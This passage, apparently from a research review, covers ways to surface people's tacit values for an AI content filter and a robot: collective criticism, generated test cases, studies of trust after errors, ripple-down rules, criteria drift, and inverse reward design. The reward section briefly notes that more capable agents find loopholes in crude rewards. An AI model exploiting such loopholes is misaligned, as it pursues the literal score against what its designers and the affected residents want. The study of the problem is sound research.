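Two further terms cover other kinds of answer. If someone says a setting y is exactly right, her answer contributes −½[((y − μ)/σ)² + ln(2πσ²)]. If her preference lies between two known ends a and b, her answer contributes ln[Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ)]. Strictly, researchers should use this last term for the rudeness limit, because the limit can't go below 0 or above 100, but doing so makes almost no difference if few people want a limit near either end. Researchers can also replace μ with Xβ, a weighted sum of facts about the person or the situation, to see whether preferences vary with those facts.

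If the average preferred limit is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, a limit of 60 will seem too high to 84% of residents. A limit of 90 will seem too high to 99.997%, so asking about it teaches the volunteers almost nothing. Medlar and colleagues acknowledge that their method wastes answers on extremes like this. They plan to try Thompson sampling, which would draw each new setting from the values that still look plausible.

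They first tested the method on a question with a known answer. They put 568 jelly beans in a jar that could hold about 1,000, and approached 60 people during coffee breaks at a conference. Each person heard a random number between 0 and 1,000, said whether the jar held more or fewer beans than that, and then made a free estimate. The average calculated from the more-or-fewer answers was 455 (95% confidence interval 383 to 527), and the average from the free estimates was 466 (410 to 521). Of the 60, 47 found the comparison less demanding than estimating.

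Neither interval contains the true figure of 568, so the method recovered what people believed, including their shared mistake. This hardly matters for preferences, since the aim is to measure what people think. The interval from the comparisons is also 1.3 times as wide as the one from the free estimates, so the comparisons would need about 1.7 times as many people to be as precise. However, people gave their free estimates second, and may have shifted them towards the random number.

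The image study dealt with a real matter of taste. Neural style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of another picture, in this case a mosaic. A style weight controls the strength of the effect, which was barely visible at 10⁸ and made the subject unrecognizable at 10¹¹. Medlar and colleagues trained 101 versions across this range, then showed 31 researchers ten random portraits each and asked whether each should look "more realistic or more artistic". The estimated best weight was 10^9.55, with a confidence interval from 10^9.36 to 10^9.73. The model supplied with the software used 10¹⁰, almost three times as much, so its developer's choice did not suit this group. The preferred weights for head shots, waist-up portraits and full-body portraits did not differ significantly.

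In the Tetris study, 50 people in a university library each played three two-minute games. The researchers drew the time a piece took to fall one row from a range of 100 to 600 milliseconds, and players said whether the game should have been faster or slower for someone of their skill. Players preferred 315 milliseconds on average, close to the 309 at which they scored best. Those who cleared more lines, knew Tetris better or liked it more tended to want a faster game, so a designer could use the results to set each person's speed. After the first game, the researchers narrowed the range according to the player's answer. This avoids wasted questions, but one careless answer could confine the remaining games to the wrong speeds.

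Collective criticism can handle only one parameter at a time, and the researchers choose both the parameter and the words for its extremes. The forum's volunteers can use it to learn how strict residents want the filter to be about rudeness, but not to discover that residents care more about accusations.

### An ordinary model on awkward cases

A capable model makes few mistakes on everyday messages, so its users need unusual ones to find out what their instructions left out. *Botender*, the system that Kuo and colleagues built, searches for such cases. For each kind of fault it looks for (vague wording, narrow wording and harm to the community), language models work through the same steps:

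1. A detector picks out a suspect phrase, such as "inappropriate language".
2. A generator writes a message that should expose the problem. It might invent a member who quotes an insult she has received and asks for help.
3. The bot replies to the message under its current instructions.
4. An evaluator checks whether the reply really shows the problem. If the bot scolds the member for the insult, the case stays. If the bot helps her, the evaluator drops it.

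A selector then chooses five of the remaining cases that seem most likely to make people think and talk.

Ninety people compared the system's provocations with standard test cases without knowing which were which. Single provocations scored higher on average than single standard cases, though Kuo and colleagues call the difference small. When asked which set of five cases exposed more problems, most participants chose the provocations. One described the standard cases as "more cut and dry". An algorithm had also written the standard cases, so the benefit came from how the system chose its cases, and not merely from having examples to look at.

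In the five-day trial on six Discord servers, participants said that 59% of their edits responded to specific cases and 37% to general issues. The algorithm had written 95% of the cases they saved. The trial's rules account for some of this activity, because each person had to create or edit a proposal every day and vote on at least one case before the system would save an edit.

One group in the trial planned a "gaslighting" bot, but hesitated to approve it after seeing its replies dismiss people's feelings. Another group worried about a task that mentioned religion, but agreed to it after seeing the bot handle the subject appropriately in the test cases. Both groups learned what they would accept by looking at particular replies. In the final survey, participants gave the cases an average of 6.3 out of 7 for revealing improvements and 5.5 for bringing out differences of opinion. These scores,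 like those from the 90 raters, are only opinions about the cases.

The search also misses some problems. One participant wanted to know when two of the bot's tasks would conflict, but the system does not look for that. And because a language model chooses which cases to show, it may miss cases that raise a concern only members of the community would recognize.

### Errors that teach only the obvious

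If the forum's filter removed "Good morning, everyone", residents would object at once, but the volunteers could have predicted that. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) studied how people react to mistakes on easy and hard cases. The sentences came from people describing a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy. A request for plenty of pockets and a hood is easy to classify, because it can only mean a jacket. "I am going to buy a new cheap one" is impossible to classify, because it could mean either. In an experiment with 225 people, three invented classifiers were each right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on impossible sentences. People thought the classifier that failed on easy sentences was the least accurate and the one that failed on impossible sentences was the most accurate.

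People therefore react little to a probe's mistakes on cases they cannot judge. The most useful mistakes are easy to judge but hard to foresee. Once residents saw the filter remove a warning about a drunk driver, they knew it was wrong, although none of them had thought to mention safety warnings. Removing "Good morning" is easy to both judge and foresee, so it wastes the residents' time, as extreme settings do in collective criticism.

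How strongly people react to an error can also show what they care about. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave an average rating of 95.8 to a system that found everyone near the tracks and 71.5 to one that missed people. The rating fell to 44.8 when the missed person was on the tracks right in front of the train. A simple count of misses would not capture this difference.

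People sometimes disagree about how serious an error is. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted people's comments on chatbot mistakes. In 40% of the comments on biased answers, people called the error minor, and in 19% they called it major. If the forum's residents were split like this over a removed post, the volunteers would know to discuss it before writing any rule.

### Patience and trust

A probe that makes many mistakes may put volunteers off before the mistakes have taught them much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after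 five.

Errors on easy diagrams did not lower the bids significantly more than errors on hard ones ($0.23 against $0.25). This seems to conflict with the results from Papenmeier and colleagues, but participants here saw a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, so they had less need to rely on a general impression. In a questionnaire, however, participants who saw errors on easy diagrams did lower their expectations of AI significantly more. For the volunteers, the number of errors probably matters most if residents have to live with the filter. If the volunteers only show residents a list of its decisions, nobody has to rely on it.

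*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) studied 54 people solving puzzles with a robot that was made to fail three times. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick one up. Some participants saw the same failure each time and others saw all three kinds. Average trust fell from 6.7 to 5.7 out of 7 after the first failure and changed much less after that. After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds thought the robot less intelligent than people who had seen the same kind twice. That difference had disappeared by the third failure, and trust did not differ significantly between the groups at any point. This is only slight evidence that predictable mistakes, like those a word list makes, do less damage than varied ones.

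Admitting a mistake had a clearer effect. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it apologized, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong. Apologizing for freezing made no significant difference. The volunteers could easily acknowledge mistakes too, by labelling the filter as a rough trial that will make some.

Correcting a system's errors may change how people see it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that people who gave feedback trusted a system less and thought it less accurate, even when it was improving. Honeycutt and colleagues extended that experiment to 107 people, who reviewed 90 images from a face detector that was right 80% of the time. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who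 redrew boxes had a more negative view of how the detector had changed over time. Honeycutt and colleagues describe the outcome as a loss of trust, but in this larger experiment the two groups did not differ significantly in their trust ratings or their estimates of accuracy.

They found no such effect with the textbook classifier, in one experiment with 144 people and another with 94. Correcting its choice of important words did not lower trust, and on average participants thought it was getting more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the kind of correction explains the difference. The position of a face is a matter of fact, whereas the importance of a word is partly a matter of opinion, so people may feel that they are teaching the system to think as they do. If so, a probe for values should reduce trust less than the face detector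 did, because objections to a filter are mostly matters of opinion. But the two tasks also differed in other ways, such as one using images and the other text. Participants may also have thought the classifier was improving because they had grown used to its reasoning. This would be a problem for the probe, because residents who get used to a filter will stop objecting to it.

Honeycutt and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people whose feedback made no visible difference became more frustrated than if they had been unable to give any. After each round, the volunteers should therefore tell residents what they have learned, even if they plan to throw the filter away.

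## How a reaction becomes a stated rule

The volunteers have to put what they have learned into words before they can tell residents. "That should have stayed" is a verdict on one message, and many different rules could produce it. People who build expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's judgement with if-then rules, face the same problem. In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton say that an expert is usually good at judging cases but not at stating knowledge in the abstract. In their method, the expert therefore judges a case first and gives a reason only when the program has got it wrong.

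### An exception for every error

Paul Compton and R. Jansen devised the method, ripple-down rules, in the late 1980s. It grew out of work on Garvan ES-1, an expert system that added comments to patients' biochemistry results for family doctors. Its rules began as simple pieces and became complicated and confusing over years of repairs, as Menzies (1996) recounts in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*. Compton and Jansen's answer was to leave old rules alone and patch each error where it occurred. In *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, Richards (2009) sets out the steps:

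1. The program starts with a default rule that applies to every case and gives the most common conclusion. In a pathology laboratory this is "no conclusion", which means that the results look normal.
2. When the expert disagrees with a conclusion, she gives the right one. The program then shows her the new case beside a stored one, which is the case that prompted someone to write the rule that has just failed. The stored case is known as a cornerstone case.
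3. She picks at least one feature that distinguishes the two cases. This becomes the condition of a new rule, which the program attaches to the failed rule as an exception. The new case becomes the cornerstone of the new rule.

In the purest versions, nobody deletes or edits a rule. An exception applies only when the rule above it does, so it cannot change conclusions elsewhere. It also cannot change the verdict on the cornerstone case, because the expert chose a condition that case does not meet.

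Suppose the forum's volunteers start with "keep" as their default. The first complaint has no stored case to go with it, so the resident simply picks a feature of the message. After that, she always has something to compare:

| Message | Filter's mistake | Feature the resident picks | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post naming a teenager as a bicycle thief | Keeps it by default | It makes an accusation | 1. Remove accusations |
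| A police appeal naming a local suspect | Removes it under rule 1 | Unlike the theft post, it comes from an official source | 2. Exception to rule 1: keep it if the source is official |
| A complaint that the council never mends the street lamps | Removes it under rule 1 | Unlike the theft post, it names no resident | 3. Exception to rule 1: keep it if it names no resident |
| A notice from the residents' association listing households behind with their fees | Keeps it under rule 2 | Unlike the police appeal, it concerns a private debt | 4. Exception to rule 2: remove it if it concerns a private debt |

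After three complaints, the filter removes accusations that name a resident and do not come from an official source. Residents who gave only examples needed four to get the volunteers to the same rule, and would have needed eight in the worst case. Fewer complaints were needed because they included reasons. If two messages differ in eight features, pointing to the one that matters supplies up to three bits of information beyond the counterexample.

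The fourth complaint is the most useful for finding tacit values. "Private debt" was not among the ten features the volunteers had been recording, and nobody had mentioned shaming people over money. Previously, a pair of messages with matching features had shown the volunteers only that their list was incomplete. When they showed the resident the pair and asked her what the difference was, she named the missing feature.

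Exceptions also make it easier to recover from a bad correction. If a resident in a bad mood reported a police appeal, the earlier method for "and" rules could not undo the mistake. With ripple-down rules, the next person to complain adds an exception below the mistaken one, which brings the appeals back.

A poorly chosen reason does more lasting damage. Suppose the theft post had a photo, the police appeal did not, and the resident picked "has no photo" as the difference. The filter would decide both messages correctly, so nothing would look wrong. It would then keep every accusation without a photo until somebody objected to one.

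Kang and colleagues tested how good the reasons have to be by using a program to simulate the expert. The program took its reasons from rules that a machine-learning method had derived from all the data, and it corrected a new system one error at a time. The cases came from chess, noughts and crosses, and the Garvan ES-1 laboratory results. The corrected systems made about as many errors as the machine-learning method did on the same cases, even when the simulated expert gave only one relevant feature at a time. A simulated expert that picked differences at random did worse. A partial reason is therefore good enough if it is relevant. But the simulated expert applied the same fixed rules throughout, which makes this an easier test than a forum would be.

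The method can split one value across several rules, which makes people's values harder to read off at the end. Rule 2 protects official messages only from rule 1. If the volunteers later add a rule against new members who mention prices, and the council opens an account to announce parking charges, the volunteers have to make the same exception again. Somebody then has to notice that both exceptions come from the value "official notices should stay".

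### Justifying a verdict and explaining it

Compton and Jansen had a philosophical reason for working this way. According to UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, a page of text from Compton's own website, they argued in 1990 that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion. Experts instead justify the conclusion as correct, and their justification is specific to the context. Richards traces the idea to observations of specialists at the Garvan Institute, who looked at a case, made a recommendation and then, if prompted, pointed to some features that supported it.

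On the forum, a resident who compares the police appeal with the theft post says that the appeal comes from an official source. If the volunteers had shown her the appeal beside a notice about a lost cat, she might have said that it concerned public safety. Both answers would be sincere, and each would be a good reason in its context. Turner warned that the assumptions people notice depend on the comparison they are making. The same is true of the reasons they give, but ripple-down rules at least record the comparison.

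Menzies proposes a way to test the idea that people change their knowledge by using it. If they did not, the set of rules for an unchanging task should eventually stop growing. The expert system Garvan ES-1 interpreted results from a laboratory instrument that stayed the same throughout the project, yet the experts kept finding important things to add. Menzies takes this as support, although he notes that a curve that levels off fits the growth as well as a straight line does.

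Menzies also cites a finding that suggests a more ordinary explanation. Catlett trained a program on eleven problems, once with all the available cases and once with a random half. Using all the cases reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point on average, but made the decision trees 53% bigger. The trees grew because the extra cases included rarer situations, not because anyone's opinions had changed, and Garvan ES-1 could have grown for the same reason. So a filter may need new exceptions every month because unusual messages keep arriving, without any change in residents' values.

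A study by Shaw provides more direct evidence. Geologists wrote down rules for a shared subject, and when they reviewed their own rules 12 weeks later, they did not fully understand or agree with them. One understood only three-fifths of what she had written. When they reviewed each other's rules, one expert agreed with just 8.3% of a colleague's.

The volunteers can use ripple-down rules without accepting the claim about explanation. They need only assume that experts are better at saying what distinguishes one case from another, a milder claim that appears in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*.

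### The record in hospital laboratories

Hospital laboratories began using ripple-down rules in 1991. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book introducing the method, describes the first system, PEIRS, which wrote comments on test results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. The laboratory put PEIRS into service with about 200 rules, and a trainee pathologist expanded it to about 2,000 while it was running. It commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 reports a day, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using it after about four years because a new information system could not pass cases to it.

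PEIRS was something like a crude model when it first went into use, and people checked its output for errors before it reached patients. The volunteers could do the same by having the filter recommend removals for a moderator to confirm.

Members of the PEIRS team later founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company in which Compton has a small shareholding. Its customers run more than 800 sets of rules at over 90 sites, and the largest set has about 16,000 rules. A pathologist typically takes a minute or two to add a rule, because she has already noticed the feature that makes the comment wrong and only has to select it. One laboratory built up 3,000 rules over eight years, spending about 28 hours on them in the first year and ten hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or about two minutes a rule.

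In *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, Compton, Peters and colleagues examined the company's logs and found that experts kept adding rules for years, and that adding a rule took no longer when the set was old or large. These figures come from people with an interest in the method's success, and they measure effort, not quality. They do show that busy specialists will keep turning objections into rules if each one takes only a couple of minutes. According to the appendix, somebody with previous experience of the method had promoted it in every industrial application but one.

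IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two statistical methods for tidying up Indian street addresses. All the methods did about equally well on addresses from the region where the researchers had developed them, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole country. The appendix suggests this is because the rules reflected an understanding of what an address should look like, whereas the statistical methods had learned the patterns of one region. If that is right, a reason can be more useful than the examples behind it when conditions change.

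### Tracing the mistake with TEIRESIAS

Teaching a program through its mistakes is older than ripple-down rules. Randall Davis built TEIRESIAS at Stanford University in the 1970s as a companion to MYCIN, an expert system that recommended treatment for bacterial infections. When a doctor thought one of MYCIN's conclusions was wrong, she asked how it had been reached. TEIRESIAS listed the rules that MYCIN had used, and she worked back through them until she found a faulty one or noticed that one was missing. She then typed a correction in English. TEIRESIAS compared it with existing rules of the same kind, suggested any condition that they usually included and hers lacked, and ran the case again.

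*Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) credits TEIRESIAS with an early and successful use of "knowledge acquisition in context" and describes another system that takes a similar approach. When a user reports a failure, this system tries to find the cause, questioning the user if necessary, and then repairs its rules.

With TEIRESIAS, the expert has to follow the program's reasoning as well as judge its answer, which is more work than ripple-down rules require. But she can then tell whether the program lacks a rule or got a fact about the case wrong. This would have helped the people who sketched models out of concepts and could not tell a missing concept from a badly scored one. Suppose the forum's filter removes a joke about a neighbour's singing. If the trace of its reasoning shows that it counted the joke as an accusation, the resident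 can correct that mistake and leave the rule about accusations alone. Without the trace, the volunteers might add an unnecessary exception for jokes.

### How far values resemble expertise

According to UNSW's page, ripple-down rules may matter even more for systems built around personal or business preferences than for expert systems. Like a pathologist reading a test result, a resident judging a post reaches a verdict quickly, finds reasons afterwards and can compare two cases more easily than write a definition.

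But if a pathologist comments that a result suggests thyroid disease, later tests can show that she was wrong. There is no such test for a resident's objection to the list of debtors, so the volunteers can check only whether her judgement is stable and fits her other judgements. Pathologists also learn shared names for the things they notice, most of which the laboratory already records as numbers, whereas residents have to invent names such as "private debt" as they go.

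One trainee wrote the rules for PEIRS, whereas a forum has many residents with equal standing. But experts can disagree too, as the geologists did, so the difference is smaller than it seems. If residents disagree about the police appeal, the volunteers could keep a separate set of exceptions for each resident and compare the sets, so that the latest objector doesn't overrule everyone else.

Ripple-down rules also rely on every stored verdict still being correct. That is reasonable for diagnoses, but a resident making a value judgment may look at last month's cornerstone case and disagree with her earlier verdict.

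### Standards that move during the work

Machine-learning researchers noticed this problem in people labelling examples to train a classifier. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls it concept evolution, meaning that a person's idea of a category changes as she works. Someone labelling web pages about cats may not have thought about lions until a page about them appears. Once she has decided whether lions count, she may need to go back over pages she has already labelled.

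Kulesza and colleagues studied the effect in five experiments. In one, reported in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so about 37 pages changed. Careless slips should move about as many pages into the category as out of it. For six of the nine experts, the changes went in one direction significantly more than the other, apparently because their idea of the category had widened or narrowed.

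The researchers' remedy, structured labelling, lets people put examples into named groups within the broad categories. A labeller unsure about lions can make a "lions" group and move the whole group to another category later. People who used this method revised their labels more often, labelled more consistently and preferred it to ordinary labelling. The group names also serve as a first draft of the rules. The forum's volunteers could make a group called "complaints about tradespeople", and residents could decide how to treat these complaints after seeing several.

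In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) report a similar effect, which they call criteria drift. Their tool, EvalGen, helps people write automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The user can edit the criteria it suggests and marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen then selects the checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners tried it on a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. They worked out their criteria by marking outputs, even though they needed criteria to mark them.

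Five of the nine changed their standards in two ways:

- They wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of bad output.
- They reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people had insisted that everything the model extracted should be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were.

One participant was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two people chose to mark outputs before settling any criteria, and both found it useful. One of them discovered rules missing from the model's instructions. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

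A probe is meant to bring out new criteria, but the change from "all" to "most" is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realized their first wording was stricter than they meant, or they may have lowered their standards to suit the model. The volunteers should record the old wording with the new one and ask people about the change later, away from the filter.

Consistent verdicts can also be misleading. One participant twice marked an output as bad, despite not thinking it was, to match earlier marks. Ripple-down rules could encourage this because they put an old verdict next to every new one. When a resident struggles to find a difference between two messages, the volunteers should let her withdraw the earlier verdict instead of pressing her for a reason.

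In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) describe Attune, a tool they built to help people score records such as essays or patient notes. A language model compares the records in pairs, gives reasons for its preferences, and derives a list of criteria from those reasons. The user can then edit the criteria, correct individual scores or change the rules that link the two. Twelve practitioners first tried a simpler version in which they could only give instructions in words. Most discovered criteria gradually, as criteria drift would predict, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete.

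Eight specialists in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation then used Attune itself. They read some records and checked them against the list. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. For example, an emergency surgeon added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in a child. After these changes, the specialists rarely returned to the list and spent their time adjusting how the criteria combined.

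The list may have settled early because it came from the records and left little to discover. But each person worked for only 35 to 40 minutes, and nobody repeated the exercise weeks later. People impressed by a ready-made list may also stop looking for what it lacks.

In a longer study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured which parts of a judgement change. They asked 63 researchers to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, usually about three weeks apart. One idea was the same both times, but the participants did not know this in advance. The participants scored each idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and rated it on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity.

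Ratings of the repeated idea were only moderately reliable. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone had given the same score twice, was 0.59. A person's score had to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the change was real. But the importance of each quality, estimated from how it predicted the overall score, stayed stable.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as drift, but the average score rose by only 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, so much of the movement could be noise. The participants' priorities were more stable than their individual verdicts. Similarly, the residents' rule that accusations matter more than rudeness may outlast their opinion of any particular post. It would therefore be a mistake for the volunteers to tune the filter closely to one week's decisions. Zhang and colleagues used the first round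 of ratings to select better ideas for the second, but the apparent improvement disappeared once they allowed for the change in scores.

### Whether the reasons are real

Psychologists have a more basic worry, which is that people may not know why they object. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their judgements and instead give a reason that seems plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. People will even defend a choice they did not make, which is called choice blindness.

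Ben Newell and David Shanks replied in 2014 that position may have mattered only through the order in which shoppers looked at the stockings. A shopper who sees no difference and settles on the last pair she examined is answering honestly when she says that its place on the table was not her reason. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller had objected in 1978 that many of the experiments set people an unfair task, because each person saw only one version of the situation and could not know what would have happened in the other. Ripple-down rules partly meet this objection by showing people two cases.

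Giving reasons may also spoil the judgement. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated with those of trained tasters at 0.55 on average. For students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, the correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words.

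Trained tasters are a questionable standard for what a student likes, but a later study by Wilson and colleagues relied only on the students' own judgments. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less happy with it a few weeks later.

Schooler had found a similar effect with faces, Polanyi's standard example of tacit knowledge: people who described a face were worse at picking it out of a line-up. More than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment for a 2014 report and found the effect again. Describing the face shortly before the line-up cut correct identifications by about 16 percentage points, while describing it 20 minutes before the line-up cut them by about 4. However, recognizing a face is a different task from deciding what one values.

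In ripple-down rules, the resident objects to the message before she gives her reason, so giving the reason cannot have distorted that verdict. It may distort her next verdict, if she starts looking for official sources because she has just talked about them. To reduce this risk, the volunteers could collect verdicts on a whole batch of messages before asking for any reasons.

They can also test the reasons the resident gives. If she says the police appeal should stay because its source is official, they can show her the same text from a neighbour. If she would keep that too, the official source was at most part of her reason. The same kind of question found the relevant features in the ten-feature example, and it relies on her verdicts rather than her explanations of them.

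Some evidence suggests that people's stated priorities do reflect how they judge. Before each round, Zhang and colleagues asked their researchers how important each of the eight qualities was. They used these answers to weight the ratings of the repeated idea, and the resulting score strongly predicted the overall quality rating that people had given. They concluded that the stated standards tracked actual judgements. However, a person who likes an idea tends to rate it highly on every quality, so almost any set of weights would predict her overall rating well. A stricter test would check whether a person's own stated weights predict her judgements better than somebody else's do.

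The same doubt applies to language models. Chopra and colleagues warn that the reasons Attune collects are after-the-fact rationalizations, and that the true cause of a model's judgement is hard to recover. They treat the resulting rules as a way to adjust the scores. The volunteers could treat residents' reasons similarly. A reason does not have to describe what went on in a resident's head, as long as the rule it leads to gives decisions that she still accepts next month.

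### Applying the rule to new cases

A reason usually refers to one case, and somebody has to decide which other cases it applies to. Attune turns a user's scoring request into constraints and shows a plan before it changes any scores. One user, reviewing lease agreements, objected to a contract full of penalties and asked Attune to give all such agreements the lowest score. Attune proposed a rule that assigned that score to any lease with severe penalties, and the user accepted it. Showing the plan first matters because "such agreements" could also have meant leases with any penalty.

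People also differ in the kind of rule they find natural. The emergency surgeon wanted nested conditions, because altered consciousness means more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A teaching assistant wanted to add and subtract points for features of an essay. Ripple-down rules would suit the surgeon, and a few weighted concepts would suit the teaching assistant.

Two people can also state a rule in the same words and mean different things. Everyone in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted a rule against hashtags, but one participant meant that the model should not extract "#Nike" in any form, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so satisfied only the second. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who rated chatbots' answers explained their ratings differently even when they all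 gave the same score. Two residents who both want a post removed may be asking for different rules, and the volunteers will find out only by showing them a case where the two rules give different results.

Once the wording is right, it can be worth a good deal. Chopra and colleagues measured how often Attune's scores matched those of experts when it had no guidance, one example for each possible score, or written scoring rules:

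| Task | No guidance | Examples | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of patients' injuries | 60% | 63% | 86% |
| Persuasiveness of essays | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| Relevance of products to a search | 56% | 57% | 62% |

Written rules did better than examples every time, but the comparison favored the rules. There were few examples, while the rules came from the guidelines published with each dataset, and the researchers matched them to Attune's criteria by hand. Rules that residents improvise after a complaint would probably help less.

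Attune enforces its rules by calculation. If the volunteers instead ask a language model to judge messages by a written rule, the model may not follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations about health by reversing the meaning of the criterion and changing nothing else. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. Gemma reversed its verdict in 16.8% of the pairs and LLaMA in 32.2%. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked their quality by hand, but a few faulty reversals could not account for a gap that large.

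The volunteers can run the same check in an afternoon with the cornerstone cases they already stored. They give the model the rule "remove accusations against named residents", then the rule "keep accusations against named residents", and count how many of its decisions change.

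## When the crude model acts: naive policies and reward functions

When the forum's filter gets a message wrong, a resident can look at the message and the decision together. A policy is harder to judge because it makes a series of choices, and each choice affects what happens next. Suppose the volunteers also run a small robot that carries parcels from the estate gate to people's doors, and a resident complains that her parcel came late. The robot may have gone round a flower bed, waited for a dog or set off with a low battery. She is reacting to the delay, and might have approved of the choice that caused it if she had known the reason. A bad choice can also go unnoticed, because nobody complains if the robot crosses the road without stopping but arrives safely.

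Residents also see only the situations that the robot's earlier choices lead to. If it never leaves the path, they will have no occasion to react to it driving on lawns. The volunteers also cannot undo a crushed tulip the way they can restore a deleted post, so, as with the filter, they should show residents the robot's plans before it acts. Showing a map of the planned route next to an alternative also lets people judge the choice itself.

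Programmers usually give a robot a reward function instead of specifying each choice. The function awards or deducts points for what happens, and the robot searches for the actions with the highest total. A crude reward, such as losing one point per metre travelled, produces a crude policy whose mistakes show what the reward leaves out. This works only if the robot is fairly good at earning points, because otherwise residents cannot tell a bad reward from bad driving. More capable agents also find loopholes that weaker ones miss, so a reward that looked harmless in an early trial may cause trouble later.

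### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a written reward as evidence of what its author wants rather than a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot takes her reward literally, it will drive straight through lava when it is later used somewhere that has it.

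Their method assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that works well in the situations she had in mind. Other rewards that would have produced the same behaviour there remain just as plausible, including those that penalize lava. The posterior, which is the probability of each candidate reward after seeing what she wrote, is:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote, M is the situation she had in mind, and w is a candidate for what she really wants. φ̃ counts the features of the behaviour her reward produces in M, such as squares of grass crossed, so w·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were her true reward. β measures how reliably she chooses good rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so that a candidate does not look likely merely because it scores everything highly.

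The parcel robot example shows how this works with two features, grass and flower beds. The robot loses one point for every square it crosses. It may lose two extra points per square of grass or none, and three extra points per square of flower bed or none, which gives four equally likely candidates. The volunteer tests the robot on a map with no flower beds. The path to the door is 10 squares long, and a shortcut is 6 squares long, 4 of them grass. She writes a reward with a grass penalty of 2 and a flower-bed penalty of 0, and the robot keeps to the path.

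If residents mind about grass, the path scores −10 and the shortcut −14. Of the four rewards she could have written, two keep the robot on the path and two send it over the lawn. With β = 0.5, the probability of her writing this one is e⁻⁵/(2e⁻⁵ + 2e⁻⁷), or 0.44. If residents do not mind about grass, the shortcut scores −6 and the probability falls to e⁻⁵/(2e⁻⁵ + 2e⁻³), or 0.06. Since the candidates started out equally likely, these are also the posterior probabilities:

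| True grass penalty | True flower-bed penalty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 25% | 44% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 44% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 6% |
| 0 | 3 | 25% | 6% |

The robot can now be 88% sure that grass matters. The probability that flower beds matter is still 50%, because the zero she wrote for them made no difference on her map.

On a new map, the direct route is 5 squares long, including 2 of flower bed, and the way round is 9. Under the written reward, the direct route scores −5 and the robot flattens the flowers. Averaging over the candidate rewards doesn't prevent this, because the direct route still scores −8. If the robot plans for the worst plausible reward, the direct route scores −11 and the robot goes round.

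Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of cautious planning on simulated maps, without human designers. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new ones were 5% lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava in simple versions of the task. In a harder version, it had 50 sensor readings per square, none of which identified lava. It still did well when the reward used the raw readings, but much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

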